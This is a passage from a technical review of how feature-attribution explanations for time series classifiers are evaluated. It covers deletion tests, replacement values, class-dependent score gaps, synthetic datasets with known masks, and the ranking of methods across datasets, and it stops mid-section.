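For its tests on real recordings, the paper resorts to zeros and means as substitute values. On Epilepsy, a set of brain recordings, replacing a random 10% of values left the transformer's performance score at 0.94 with either substitute. Replacing the 10% that TimeX++ ranked highest lowered the score to 0.845 with means and to 0.355 with zeros. The random control suggests that zeros lower this classifier's score only at some positions. But it doesn't show how much of the extra drop at the top-ranked steps comes from removing evidence and how much from introducing a misleading shape.

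### Realistic replacement values

A generative model could fill each gap with values that fit the surrounding series and so avoid artificial jumps. But a good enough model may restore the evidence that was deleted. One that has learned the shape of heartbeats could reconstruct a deleted peak from the rest of the beat, and the prediction would stay the same even if the classifier relied entirely on that peak. The test would then measure whether the peak contains information that is missing elsewhere in the series, and, as with ROAR, a faithful attribution could fail the test because the evidence is redundant.

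The generator in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* could also restore deleted evidence if it were used in a deletion test. It receives the whole original series as well as the mask, and its training rewards output that preserves the classifier's prediction. This design suits its purpose of producing explanations. It is also unclear how realistic the generated series are. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) object that the output of an earlier information-bottleneck method still lay outside the training distribution, and they instead rebuild each series from a small number of learned features.

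Šimić and colleagues doubted generative models because of the differences between ResNet and Inception on the fetal heart set ECG1. The best replacement also varied among the other three architectures. With regions of 2.5%, the highest CMI_max came from copied neighbouring windows for the LSTM (0.77), a flat line at the sample mean for the transformer (0.77), and half-strength noise for the MLP (0.83). A generator trained only on the heart recordings would give all five networks the same replacement values.

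This is a good reason to test any generator on several architectures, but weak evidence against generators in general. The comparison relies on CMI_max, which can be high for absurd replacements, particularly with MLPs. Half-strength noise may have come first for the MLP because the network responds strongly to jagged input. Zheng and colleagues' noise-degraded attributions would allow a fairer comparison between generated and simple replacements, because the correct order of those attributions doesn't depend on the deletion test.

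## Why scores differ between classes

A classifier has no "don't know" output, so its class probabilities must add up to 1 even for a series unlike anything in its training data. A given replacement value may push those probabilities towards the same class every time. Series from that class then keep their predicted label whichever steps the test replaces, so their scores stay near zero even if the attributions are correct.

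### When the replacement resembles a class

Suppose a classifier detects engine faults by checking for a pulse. If the series contains one anywhere, the classifier gives "fault" a probability of 0.95. Otherwise it gives "no fault" a probability of 0.95. The test replaces values with zeros and stops once half of them are replaced. For a faulty engine, if an attribution method ranks the pulse first, its MoRF curve drops to 0.05 at once and its LeRF curve stays at 0.95, so its DS is 0.90.

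For a healthy engine, the zeros only replace one pulse-free stretch with another, so both curves stay at 0.95 and DS is zero whether the ranking is perfect, random or reversed. If half the engines are healthy, the perfect method averages 0.45, the same as a method that is mediocre on every series.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a related problem in image classifiers. Masking any small part of a picture made CNNs output the wrong class, and the networks seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that the errors can consistently favour one class. Their classifier recognised a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, leaving the tumour visible.

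They measure this skew by deleting random parts of the inputs and counting the predicted classes before and after. The bias is the KL divergence of the new class shares from the original ones. If an even split becomes 90% "no fault" and 10% "fault", the bias is 0.37, and if every altered series becomes "no fault", it is 0.69. The measure needs no attributions, so an experimenter can use it to check a replacement method before running the benchmark.

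Label counts on time series fit the same pattern. With single-step replacements on FordA, six of Schlegel and Keim's seven attribution methods each changed between 1,743 and 1,746 labels. Class 1 makes up 48.7% of the training set, according to Baer and colleagues, or about 1,754 series, so nearly all the changes may have come from that class. On FordB, replacing single steps with zeros changed 1,777 labels with KernelSHAP, which is also close to the size of class 1, about 1,774 series. But replacing longer stretches with zeros changed almost twice as many, so labels in both classes must have changed. The effect therefore depends on whether the test replaces single steps or longer stretches, as well as on the replacement value.

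### Class gaps on four datasets

Baer and colleagues tested for class differences on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, with a ResNet and an InceptionTime network for each dataset. They compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, feature occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the series. They drew 300 test series from each class and replaced 2% of the time steps at a time, up to half the series. They used six named replacement methods (zero, the subsequence mean, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, inverse and a flipped sign) and nine constants from -2 to 2.

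On FordB, with InceptionTime and the subsequence mean, scores for class 0 clustered around zero, while those for class 1 varied widely. The class means below follow from the published averages and class-adjusted scores, given that each class contains half the series.

| Attribution method | Average DS | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.167 |
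| Gradient SHAP | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | -0.070 | -0.006 | -0.134 |
| Plain gradients | -0.071 | 0.016 | -0.158 |

In class 1, the test clearly separates occlusion from plain gradients, whose ranking is worse than random. In class 0, plain gradients come first, but by a meaningless margin. The benchmark's ranking of the five methods therefore comes almost entirely from class 1, which is half of the data.

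The replacement methods with the highest averages often had the largest class gaps. These are the results for occlusion on FordA with InceptionTime:

| Replacement method | Average DS | Weaker class | Stronger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.205 | -0.001 | 0.411 |
| Subsequence mean | 0.198 | 0.000 | 0.396 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.141 | 0.002 | 0.280 |
| Flipped sign | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Uniform noise | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.038 |
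| Inverse | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.036 |

Baer and colleagues conclude that the successful replacement methods work mainly by exploiting how the model treats particular classes. Methods with higher average scores do show larger gaps between the two classes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the pattern is partly arithmetic. If one class stays at zero, the gap is always twice the average, so a higher average means a larger gap. It is more striking that none of the six methods changed the weaker class's score.

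Changing the constant didn't solve the problem either. For occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, a constant of 0.5 gave the weaker class a mean of 0.039, compared with 0.015 for zero. Negative constants often made the weaker class's mean negative. On Wafer, with the same network and attribution method, the mean was -0.423 with a constant of -1.5 and 0.056 with a constant of 1.

Class means can also change the interpretation of a poor result. On Wafer, with the ResNet and Gaussian noise, occlusion looked like the worst of the five methods, with an average of -0.164, but its two class means were -0.367 and 0.039. In the class with the negative mean, noise did far more damage in the steps that occlusion ranked lowest than in those it ranked highest, perhaps because the noise itself pushed the ResNet's prediction towards the other class.

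### The class-adjusted score

To penalise such gaps, Baer and colleagues subtract a term $\Delta$ from the average degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta .$$

The experimenter sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With two classes, $\Delta$ is half the difference between their mean scores:

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\,\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big| .$$

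With $C$ classes, it is half the average difference over all pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\big| .$$

If an attribution method scores 1 in one class and 0 in the other, and the classes are equally large, the average is 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and $\mathrm{DS}_c$ with $\alpha=1$ is 0. This adjustment is useful when averages are misleading. For Integrated Gradients with InceptionTime on Wafer, replacing values with zero gives a higher average score than replacing them with the subsequence mean (0.079 against 0.054). But the class means are 0.009 and 0.149 with zero, and 0.048 and 0.060 with the subsequence mean. $\mathrm{DS}_c$ is higher for the subsequence mean, which tests both classes.

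With two equal classes and $\alpha=1$, subtracting half the gap from the average gives the lower class mean, although Baer and colleagues describe this setting as giving equal weight to correctness and consistency. A method that scores 0.02 in both classes therefore ranks above one that scores 0.90 and 0.01. If the replacement value leaves one class at zero, every attribution method gets an adjusted score near zero. In the FordB example, the adjusted scores for occlusion, Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients are 0.014, 0.014 and 0.013. These low scores are a useful warning about the test, but they should not be counted against the attribution methods.

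The adjusted score also depends on class balance. Normal wafers (class 1) make up 89.2% of Wafer's test set. If a method scores 1 on them and 0 on the abnormal ones, the average over the test set is 0.892. $\Delta$ is still 0.5, so $\mathrm{DS}_c$ is 0.392 instead of the 0 it would be with balanced classes. If the two class scores are swapped, the average is 0.108 and $\mathrm{DS}_c$ is -0.392. A negative score normally indicates a reversed ranking, but the ranking isn't reversed in either class here.

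The experiments by Baer and colleagues avoid this problem because they use equally sized samples from each class. Other benchmarks, including that of Šimić and colleagues, score whole test sets, so their averages for Wafer mostly describe normal wafers. Class proportions can change the average substantially. For occlusion with the ResNet and the subsequence mean, the class means are 0.038 and 0.620. At Wafer's natural proportions, the average would be 0.557 if normal wafers were the responsive class and 0.101 if abnormal ones were. Averaging the class means instead of the scores of individual series removes the effect of class proportions.

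With many classes, the penalty can be small even when one class fails completely. If one of seven equally large classes scores 0 and the other six score 0.5, the average is 0.429 and $\Delta$ is only 0.071, which leaves an adjusted score of 0.357. Baer and colleagues give a similar warning about ElectricDevices, where the adjustment lowered the scores much less than on FordA and FordB. The smaller penalties on ElectricDevices don't show that all seven classes of household device responded.

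### When the gap is genuine

Scores can differ between classes even when the test is sound, because the attribution method may work better for one class or the classifier may use its evidence differently. Šimić and colleagues scored the two classes of FordA separately on five trained ResNets, with small regions, and found clearly higher CMI_max values for "symptom" than for "no symptom". They explain that the network needs fewer time points to detect a symptom, so the MoRF curve falls after only a few deletions.

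This alone can produce a gap between the scores of two perfect attributions. In the earlier example with 40 regions, a perfect ranking had a normalised DDS of 0.69 when the classifier relied equally on five regions and 0.44 when it relied equally on ten. The plain DS is less sensitive, at 0.90 and 0.78. A penalty for class differences would lower the method's score on either metric, even though its rankings contain no errors.

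The explanation is plausible for FordA, but a network that defaults to "no symptom" would produce the same gap. The two accounts are closely related, because a network can detect a symptom from one part of a recording but needs the whole recording to rule one out.

The curves help to distinguish two cases in which DS is close to zero. If the evidence is spread evenly over the series, both curves fall together as the deletions accumulate. If the replacement resembles the predicted class, both stay high. The clusters around zero on FordB could come from either case, and readers can't tell which when a benchmark publishes only the scores.

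Tests on synthetic data don't settle why scores differ between classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) found differences between classes both in deletion scores and in comparisons with the known answer, and these differences were often in opposite directions.

### Aiming the replacement at another class

If replacing values with zeros can't weaken a "no fault" prediction, the experimenter can use values that push the classifier towards "fault". *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind called AUC Difference. It computes the mean series of each class and picks the one to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability of the originally predicted class. Deletion replaces the top-ranked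 steps with values from this opposite series. Insertion starts with the opposite series and restores the original values in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

An insertion curve is a LeRF deletion curve read backwards, so this is essentially the degradation score with two changes. Each predicted class has its own replacement, chosen to count against that class, and the process continues until the whole series has changed.

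The class mean may still be a poor choice of replacement values. If engine recordings are not aligned in time, their peaks and troughs cancel when averaged. The average of 1,800 such waves is only about 2% as high as the originals, so both class means would be almost flat and the test would again amount to replacing values with zeros. Gestures that start at the same moment keep their shape better. For recordings like FordA's, a real series from the other class would be a more sensible source of values, although it can introduce jumps at the edges of the replaced segment.

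The choice of test affects conclusions about attribution methods. Papadeas and colleagues computed SHAP values on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, for MiniRocket, a classifier that feeds the output of many short filters into a linear model. SHAP replaced missing values with either zeros or the average training series. The average series scored better on AUC Difference, while zeros scored better on Turbé and colleagues' AUCS, computed with noise and mean replacements. With the average series, accuracy in the AUCS test fell slightly and then rose again as more of the data was replaced, which violates the test's basic assumption. AUC Difference isn't neutral either, because the class means it uses resemble the average series that SHAP used.

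Class-aimed values also change what the test measures, because copying part of a faulty engine's recording into a healthy one adds evidence for a fault as well as removing evidence against it. In the pulse example, inserting a pulse anywhere would make the classifier predict "fault". Both curves would drop sharply at the first deletion, and DS would still be zero. No region of the healthy recording matters more than another, so there is no ranking for the test to confirm.

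Baer and colleagues recommend publishing results for each class and testing individual series with several replacements that target different classes. A useful report would give the number of series, the mean score and both average curves for every class. It would also give the class that the classifier predicts when each replacement fills random regions. For each class, at least one replacement should be able to lower the predicted probability without ruining every prediction. If no replacement can do this for a class, the report should list that class as untested and exclude its zeros from the attribution method's average.

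## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

For real recordings, nobody knows which time steps should get high scores, so a deletion test can only check attributions against changes in the classifier's output. With synthetic data, the experimenter plants the pattern that distinguishes the classes, records its position, and measures whether the high attributions fall there. This comparison needs no replacement values, so it avoids the distribution shift they cause. But it is valid only if the classifier relies on the planted pattern, which training doesn't guarantee.

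### Building the data

Most designs add a pattern to a background:

$$x = n + f .$$

Here $n$ is noise or another signal that doesn't depend on the class, and $f$ is zero except in one window, where it contains the pattern for the class. The ground-truth mask is 1 inside the window and 0 outside.

Researchers used to write their own generator for each study. The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) builds the series, stores the masks and computes the scores. Its worked example has two classes of 100-step series with the same background noise. Class 0 contains a smooth pulse and class 1 a burst of waves that repeat every 10 steps. Both patterns last 30 steps and start at random positions, so a classifier can't tell the classes apart by position. The user can save all the settings in a short configuration file, and anyone with that file and the random seeds can recreate the data.

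After generating the synthetic data, the experimenter trains a classifier, discards it if its accuracy is poor, and computes attributions for new series from the same generator. Such tests are still common. *CoLaX* scores its explanations against masks on four synthetic datasets and uses removal tests for the UCR archive, which has no masks.

### Scoring attributions against the mask

Suppose the pattern in a ten-step series occupies steps 4, 5 and 6 (the mask), and an attribution method gives the ten steps the scores 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 3, 7, 0, 0 and 0. The experimenter picks a threshold and selects every step that scores at least that much. *Precision* is the share of the selected steps that lie in the mask. *Recall* is the share of the mask's steps that are selected.

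| Threshold | Selected steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 4, 7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 to 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | all | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, gives an area of 0.711. A common alternative averages the precision at the three thresholds where recall rises and gives 0.756, so scores from different programs aren't always comparable.

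A long pattern is easier to hit by chance. Random attributions have an expected precision equal to the prevalence $p$, the share of the series that the mask covers. They would score about 0.2 on a pattern that fills a fifth of the series and 0.4 on one twice as long. Baer and colleagues correct for this in their synthetic study:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p} .$$

The corrected score is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example, $p$ is 0.3 and the corrected score is 0.59.

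Other localisation scores are simpler. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the fraction of the *k* highest-scoring steps that lie inside the mask, where *k* is the number of steps in the mask, here two out of three. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask, here 18 out of 30, or 0.6. The *pointing game* checks only whether the highest-scoring step is inside the mask.

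### The 2020 benchmark

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large benchmark of this kind. It combined ten layouts of the pattern with seven background processes, such as plain noise, noisy waves and series in which each value depends on the one before. Each series in the 70 datasets had 50 channels and 50 time steps. The pattern was a constant added to a block of values in one class and subtracted in the other. The largest blocks covered more than 35% of the values and the smallest less than 5%. In some layouts, the block's position varied between series.

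They tested ten attribution methods and a random control on four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is a CNN designed for long sequences. They reported results only for classifiers with more than 95% accuracy.

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel mattered at a time step, nearly all 50 channels got high scores there. The architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. On the LSTM, deleting the top-ranked values did not lower accuracy clearly more than deleting random ones. Attribution maps looked accurate for single-channel series, like those in the UCR datasets, but the evidence was a few example images.

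Ismail and colleagues proposed *temporal saliency rescaling* (TSR), which can be added to any attribution method. It sets all the channels at time $t$ to zero, recomputes the attributions $R$, and adds up the changes over the whole map:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} \big| R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X^{(t)}) \big| .$$

For time steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, it does the same for each channel. The final score is the time score multiplied by the channel score. With 50 channels and 50 steps, this can take 2,550 attribution maps instead of one.

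The table shows results for the TCN. The first figure in each pair is the area under the precision-recall curve. The second is the area under the accuracy curve as high-scoring values are deleted, so lower is better.

| Attribution method | Block in the middle | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.331 / 64.90 | 0.225 / 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 / 64.00 | 0.241 / 92.90 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.344 / 68.30 | 0.288 / 94.05 |
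| Gradients with TSR | 0.399 / 62.20 | 0.335 / 84.00 |

TSR improved both measures, but 0.399 is still low. In the full-sized block, more than 35% of the values are informative, so a random selection would have a precision above 0.35. The two measures also conflict. With the block in the middle, SmoothGrad had the worst localisation of the four methods but the second-best deletion result. Ismail and colleagues repeatedly found that the methods that lowered accuracy fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

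Their precision and recall weight each value by its attribution, so missing a step of the pattern lowers recall less when that step has a lower score. In the ten-step example, the top three steps have a weighted recall of 15/18, or 0.83, because they miss step 6, which has a score of 3. If the method had given step 6 a score of zero, weighted recall would be 1, even though the method would have ignored a third of the pattern.

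### Specialised methods against plain ones

*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) turned these designs into a benchmarking tool with 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets. They trained a ResNet-style CNN and a small LSTM on each dataset and kept those with over 90% accuracy. They compared gradients, Gradient SHAP, SmoothGrad and occlusion with four methods made for time series: TSR; LEFTIST, a version of LIME that alters whole segments; and two counterfactual methods, which change a series until the classifier assigns it to another class.

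None of the specialised methods was better than the plain ones overall. TSR slightly lowered rank accuracy on both types of data. On single-channel data it raised mass accuracy for gradients and lowered it for Gradient SHAP. The single-channel results are weaker evidence against the 2020 gains than the multichannel results, because TSR was designed to separate channels and a single-channel series has only one.

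Höllig and colleagues also report that localisation got worse as the pattern got smaller. Part of this decline arises because neither of their localisation scores corrects for chance. Random attributions would average more than 0.35 on the largest patterns and less than 0.05 on the smallest, so an attribution method could be equally far above chance on both and still appear to fail on small patterns.

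### When the classifier doesn't follow the mask

The main objection to all these scores is that they judge an attribution, which should describe the model, against a mask that describes the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) treat the two as different notions of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

A model may need only a small part of the pattern to classify a series correctly. In the 2020 benchmark's largest blocks, at least 875 values are shifted up by 1 in one class and down by 1 in the other. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average of nine of these values has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used only those nine would be almost perfect, but an attribution that correctly marked only those nine would have a recall of about 1%. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model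 might not need all the informative values.

A trained network can reach high accuracy using only some of the relevant evidence, so its accuracy doesn't show which evidence it used. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on synthetic pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The classifier reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

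A model may also use information outside the mask. Baer warns that the generator can introduce accidental differences between the classes. For example, a pulse that is always positive raises the average of the series. Z-normalisation subtracts that average from every step, so the background is lower in series with larger pulses, and the steps outside the mask then contain information about the class.

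The absence of a pattern can also be evidence for a class. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs with a watermark at the top in one class and at the bottom in the other. A model could recognise the second class by the empty top edge. An attribution that marks the top edge would then be correct, but scoring it against a mask that covers only the bottom watermark would count it as an error.

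An attribution can also score well without reflecting the model. *ShapeX* (2025) objects that the planted segments in common datasets such as FreqShapes have much larger values than their surroundings, so the test resembles anomaly detection. For example, if a pattern raises the level by 2 in noise of standard deviation 1, ranking the steps by their raw values, without using the classifier, puts a random step from the pattern above a random background step 92% of the time. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each gradient by the step's value, so the larger values may raise its score even if the gradients are uninformative.

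### Designs that check or force what the model uses

Some designs remove the shortcuts. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) subtracts the mean from each planted pattern so that the average of the input window doesn't reveal the pattern. LowVar, one of the datasets that Oublal and colleagues use, places the evidence in a stretch that varies less than the surrounding noise, so a method that only highlights large values fails. Turbé and colleagues' two-frequency task requires a classifier to use both channels, although the classifier could still identify each frequency from a few cycles.

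*CENDRe* (2026) treats the absence of each pattern as a separate concept, with its own mask marking the regions where the pattern is absent.

Zhou and colleagues build tests with known answers from natural data. They assign labels to real images at random, so that no classifier can do better than 50% on average. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred patch, to all the images with one label. A classifier that then reaches 95% accuracy must be using the artefact. The same procedure would work on the engine recordings in FordA. Randomising the labels and adding a pulse to every series in one class would create a known answer against a background of real engine noise.

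One study trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the region where the artefact, a watermark, could appear. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its attribution in that region, which covered 40% of the image on average. The test justifies a score like mass accuracy, because the network doesn't need information from outside the region, but not recall, because the network may need only a corner of the watermark.

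Zhang and colleagues also set the network's weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of certain colours, so each of those pixels contributes equally. A version of DeepLIFT SHAP highlighted the correct pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. On a hand-built network, such an error clearly comes from the attribution method. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a good result is less informative, because the method may still fail on trained networks.

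Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and measure what it uses. They remove one component $S_j$ of a synthetic input at a time, and the change in the output becomes the correct answer for that component:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j) .$$

Their framework covers time series as well as images and tables. In additive data, a pattern can be removed cleanly, because subtracting it leaves the original background without a flat patch or a jump. But if every training series contained a pattern, a series without one is still unfamiliar to the classifier. The formula is also the one occlusion uses, so it favours occlusion and assigns a "correct" importance of zero to redundant evidence, such as the two pulses in the toy classifier.

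Experimenters could also use clean removal to check the mask. They could subtract only the first half of each pattern, then only the second half, and see whether the predictions change. If removing one of the halves never changes the predictions, the mask is too large for that classifier, and recall scores based on that mask mean little.

### Patterns with no single position

Some patterns have no specific position in time. For example, a worn bearing may make a machine vibrate faster throughout the recording, so every time step carries a little of the evidence. The mask then covers the whole series, every attribution has a precision of 1, and the corrected AUC-PR is undefined because it reduces to 0/0.

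In 2023, *What about the Latent Space?* compared two kinds of classification problem in ten experiments. In four, the class depended on a short shape at a random or fixed position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the waves that made up the series, two for each property. The paper tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and an attention-based method on several classifiers. It reports that the heatmaps were not interpretable when the class depended on frequency, phase or amplitude.

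The classifiers' accuracy varied, which limits some of the comparisons. The CNN averaged only 62% when the class depended on a short shape, and the LSTM 52% when it depended on phase, barely better than guessing. Poor heatmaps for these models are therefore weak evidence about the attribution methods. Every classifier exceeded 90% when the class depended on frequency or amplitude, so there was a learned pattern to explain. An attribution to single time steps may be faithful here, because every step contributed, but still fail to show the user that the class depended on frequency. The paper recommends counterfactual methods in such cases. Plotting a similar series from the other class over the original can make a shifted peak visible.

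Another solution is to attribute the prediction to frequencies instead of time steps. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) places a layer in front of a trained classifier. The layer converts a signal's frequency components into the time series that the classifier expects, and LRP passes the attributions back through it to the frequencies. On a low-noise task with known frequencies, nearly all the positive relevance fell on the correct ones. *FreqRISE* (2024) needs no access to the network's internals. It removes random sets of frequencies, converts the signal back to a time series and records the classifier's output, using 3,000 random masks on its synthetic data.

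The partial-use objection also applies to frequencies. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) used some series that contained both a short shape and a dominant frequency. For some of the models, the frequency contributed much more than the shape to the internal activations, and the attributions showed the frequency even when plotted over time. Scoring against a mask around the short shape would count those attributions as errors, although they describe the models correctly.

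### When localisation and deletion disagree

Localisation scores and deletion scores should usually agree if both measure the quality of attributions. Baer and colleagues tested this in June 2025 on eight synthetic datasets, to learn why deletion scores differ between classes. Each series had 150 steps of noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one pattern at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave that repeats every 10 steps, or a trend that climbs from zero.

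Both classes in a dataset had the same type of pattern. In the four amplitude datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps and had an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the four length datasets, the amplitude was 2 and the pattern lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each dataset had 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series.

They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. They computed gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion. For the deletion test, they replaced single steps with zeros or with noise like the background, and stopped when they had replaced as many steps as the pattern contained. The table gives the corrected AUC-PR for each class, averaged over both networks and all three methods.

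| Pattern | Amplitude differs: class 0 | Class 1 | Length differs: class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Localisation was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score favoured class 0 in six. A researcher who saw only the degradation scores would usually have concluded that the attributions were better for the class where they located the pattern less well.

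Baer and colleagues also compared the two scores series by series and found rank correlations from -0.18 to 0.291. For sine waves of different amplitude, the correlation was -0.18 in class 0 and 0.112 in class 1. Weak correlations are less surprising than the reversal between classes, because all the series in one class are generated the same way. Real differences in attribution quality between them may therefore be small compared with the noise in both scores.

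Their results support their conclusion that deletion scores are not a reliable guide to whether an attribution finds the distinguishing pattern. They also argue that the attribution methods must really work better for some classes than for others, because class differences appear on both measures. This argument is weaker, because the masks may favour class 1. In the level dataset with different amplitudes, ranking the steps by raw value puts a pattern step above a background step 92% of the time in class 1 and 76% in class 0. A class gap in localisation could therefore arise because the pattern is easier to see in one class, whatever the classifier does.

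The masks also include steps that hold almost no evidence. A 60-step pulse with an amplitude of 2 is less than 0.3 high, well below the noise, over about a third of its window. A classifier gains little from using those steps, and a faithful attribution loses recall by leaving them out.

Evidence of the class can also lie outside the masks, especially when the patterns differ in length. To tell a short pattern from a long one, a classifier needs the steps after the short one ends, which are not in the mask. Standardisation may add another clue. If Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately, as their description suggests, the background in the level dataset with different lengths averages about -0.31 in class 0 and -0.57 in class 1. The average of the unmasked steps alone would then identify the class in more than 99% of series. Five of the six class 1 scores in this dataset were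 below zero, which is worse than chance. This would make sense if the networks relied on the background. Baer and colleagues suggest instead that attributions for raised levels concentrate on the edges, where the level changes. They accept that a model may legitimately use only these few steps, and that their scores would then underrate a good attribution.

In the deletion tests, the degradation score mostly favoured class 0, although it would be expected to favour class 1. Class 0 has the weaker or shorter pattern, so removing a pattern should make a class 1 series look more like class 0 and leave a class 0 series in its class. One possible explanation is that every training series contained a pattern, so the networks never learned how to classify a series that had lost most of it and could assign such a series to either class.

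In the length datasets, the test also deleted 30 steps from class 0 and 60 from class 1, so the two classes' degradation scores are hard to compare. If the MoRF curve falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the first 15 deletions and the LeRF curve stays at 1, the score is 0.77 after 30 deletions and 0.88 after 60. If the LeRF curve instead drops to 0 after the 30th deletion, the score after 60 is 0.38. The unequal stopping points can therefore favour either class. They can't explain the whole reversal, because it also occurred in amplitude datasets, where the test deleted 60 steps from each class.

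The study covers two convolutional architectures, three general-purpose attribution methods and single patterns in one channel, so the disagreement may be weaker or stronger in other settings. Repeating the study with equal numbers of deletions would remove one cause of the disagreement. Subtracting parts of each pattern would show which time steps the networks use, and therefore how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the masks.

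## Ranking methods across many datasets

Someone who has trained a classifier usually wants a sensible default attribution method. To find one, researchers test the same methods on several datasets and classifiers and combine the results into a single ranking. The ranking can depend on how they combine the results.

### Average scores and average ranks

The simplest way to rank methods is to average each method's scores over the datasets. Suppose method A scores 0.80, 0.28 and 0.25 on three datasets, and method B scores 0.65, 0.32 and 0.30. A has the higher average (0.44 against 0.42) because of its large lead on the first dataset, although B scores higher on the other two. Scores also run higher on some datasets. With a ResNet and small regions, the best CMI was about 0.45 on FordA and 0.81 on the fetal heart dataset ECG1, so ECG1 would have more influence on an average.

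Averaging ranks removes the difference in scale. B now wins, with an average rank of 1.33 against A's 1.67. But a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.4, and the ranks depend on which other methods are included. Suppose A wins on one dataset and B on another, so they tie. If a new method ranks between them on the first dataset and last on the second, A moves ahead, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

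Šimić and colleagues rank the attribution methods separately for each replacement method. They then average the ranks, weighting each by the squared CMI_max of its replacement method. They illustrate this with four attribution methods and two replacement methods. One of the four, Guided GradCAM, multiplies a GradCAM heatmap by a filtered gradient map.

| Attribution method | Rank with uniform noise (CMI) | Rank with sample mean (CMI) | Weighted average rank | Unweighted average rank |
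|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2 (0.045) | 1 (0.451) | 1.012 | 1.5 |
| Guided GradCAM | 3 (0.041) | 2 (0.425) | 2.012 | 2.5 |
| Feature ablation | 1 (0.049) | 3 (0.310) | 2.977 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4 (0.025) | 4 (0.161) | 4 | 4 |

The first two weighted averages printed in the paper, 1.017 and 2.017, are slightly wrong because of a division error, but the order is unaffected. The weights are 0.0024 for noise and 0.203 for the sample mean, so the sample mean counts 84 times as much and almost entirely determines the ranking. With equal weights, feature ablation ranks second instead of Guided GradCAM.

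The unequal weights are reasonable here because, with noise, only 0.008 separates the top three methods, which could easily be chance. Feature ablation would regain second place only if noise carried more than a third of the total weight. For that, the CMI_max for noise would have to be at least 71% of that for the sample mean, and in the example it is 11%. However, the weights are subject to the same circularity as CMI_max.

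### What pooled ranks hide

The full experiment ranked ten methods, including the random control. The ranks below are averages for each architecture over five datasets and two region sizes. Input × gradient, a simpler method related to Integrated Gradients, multiplies each gradient by the input value at that time step.

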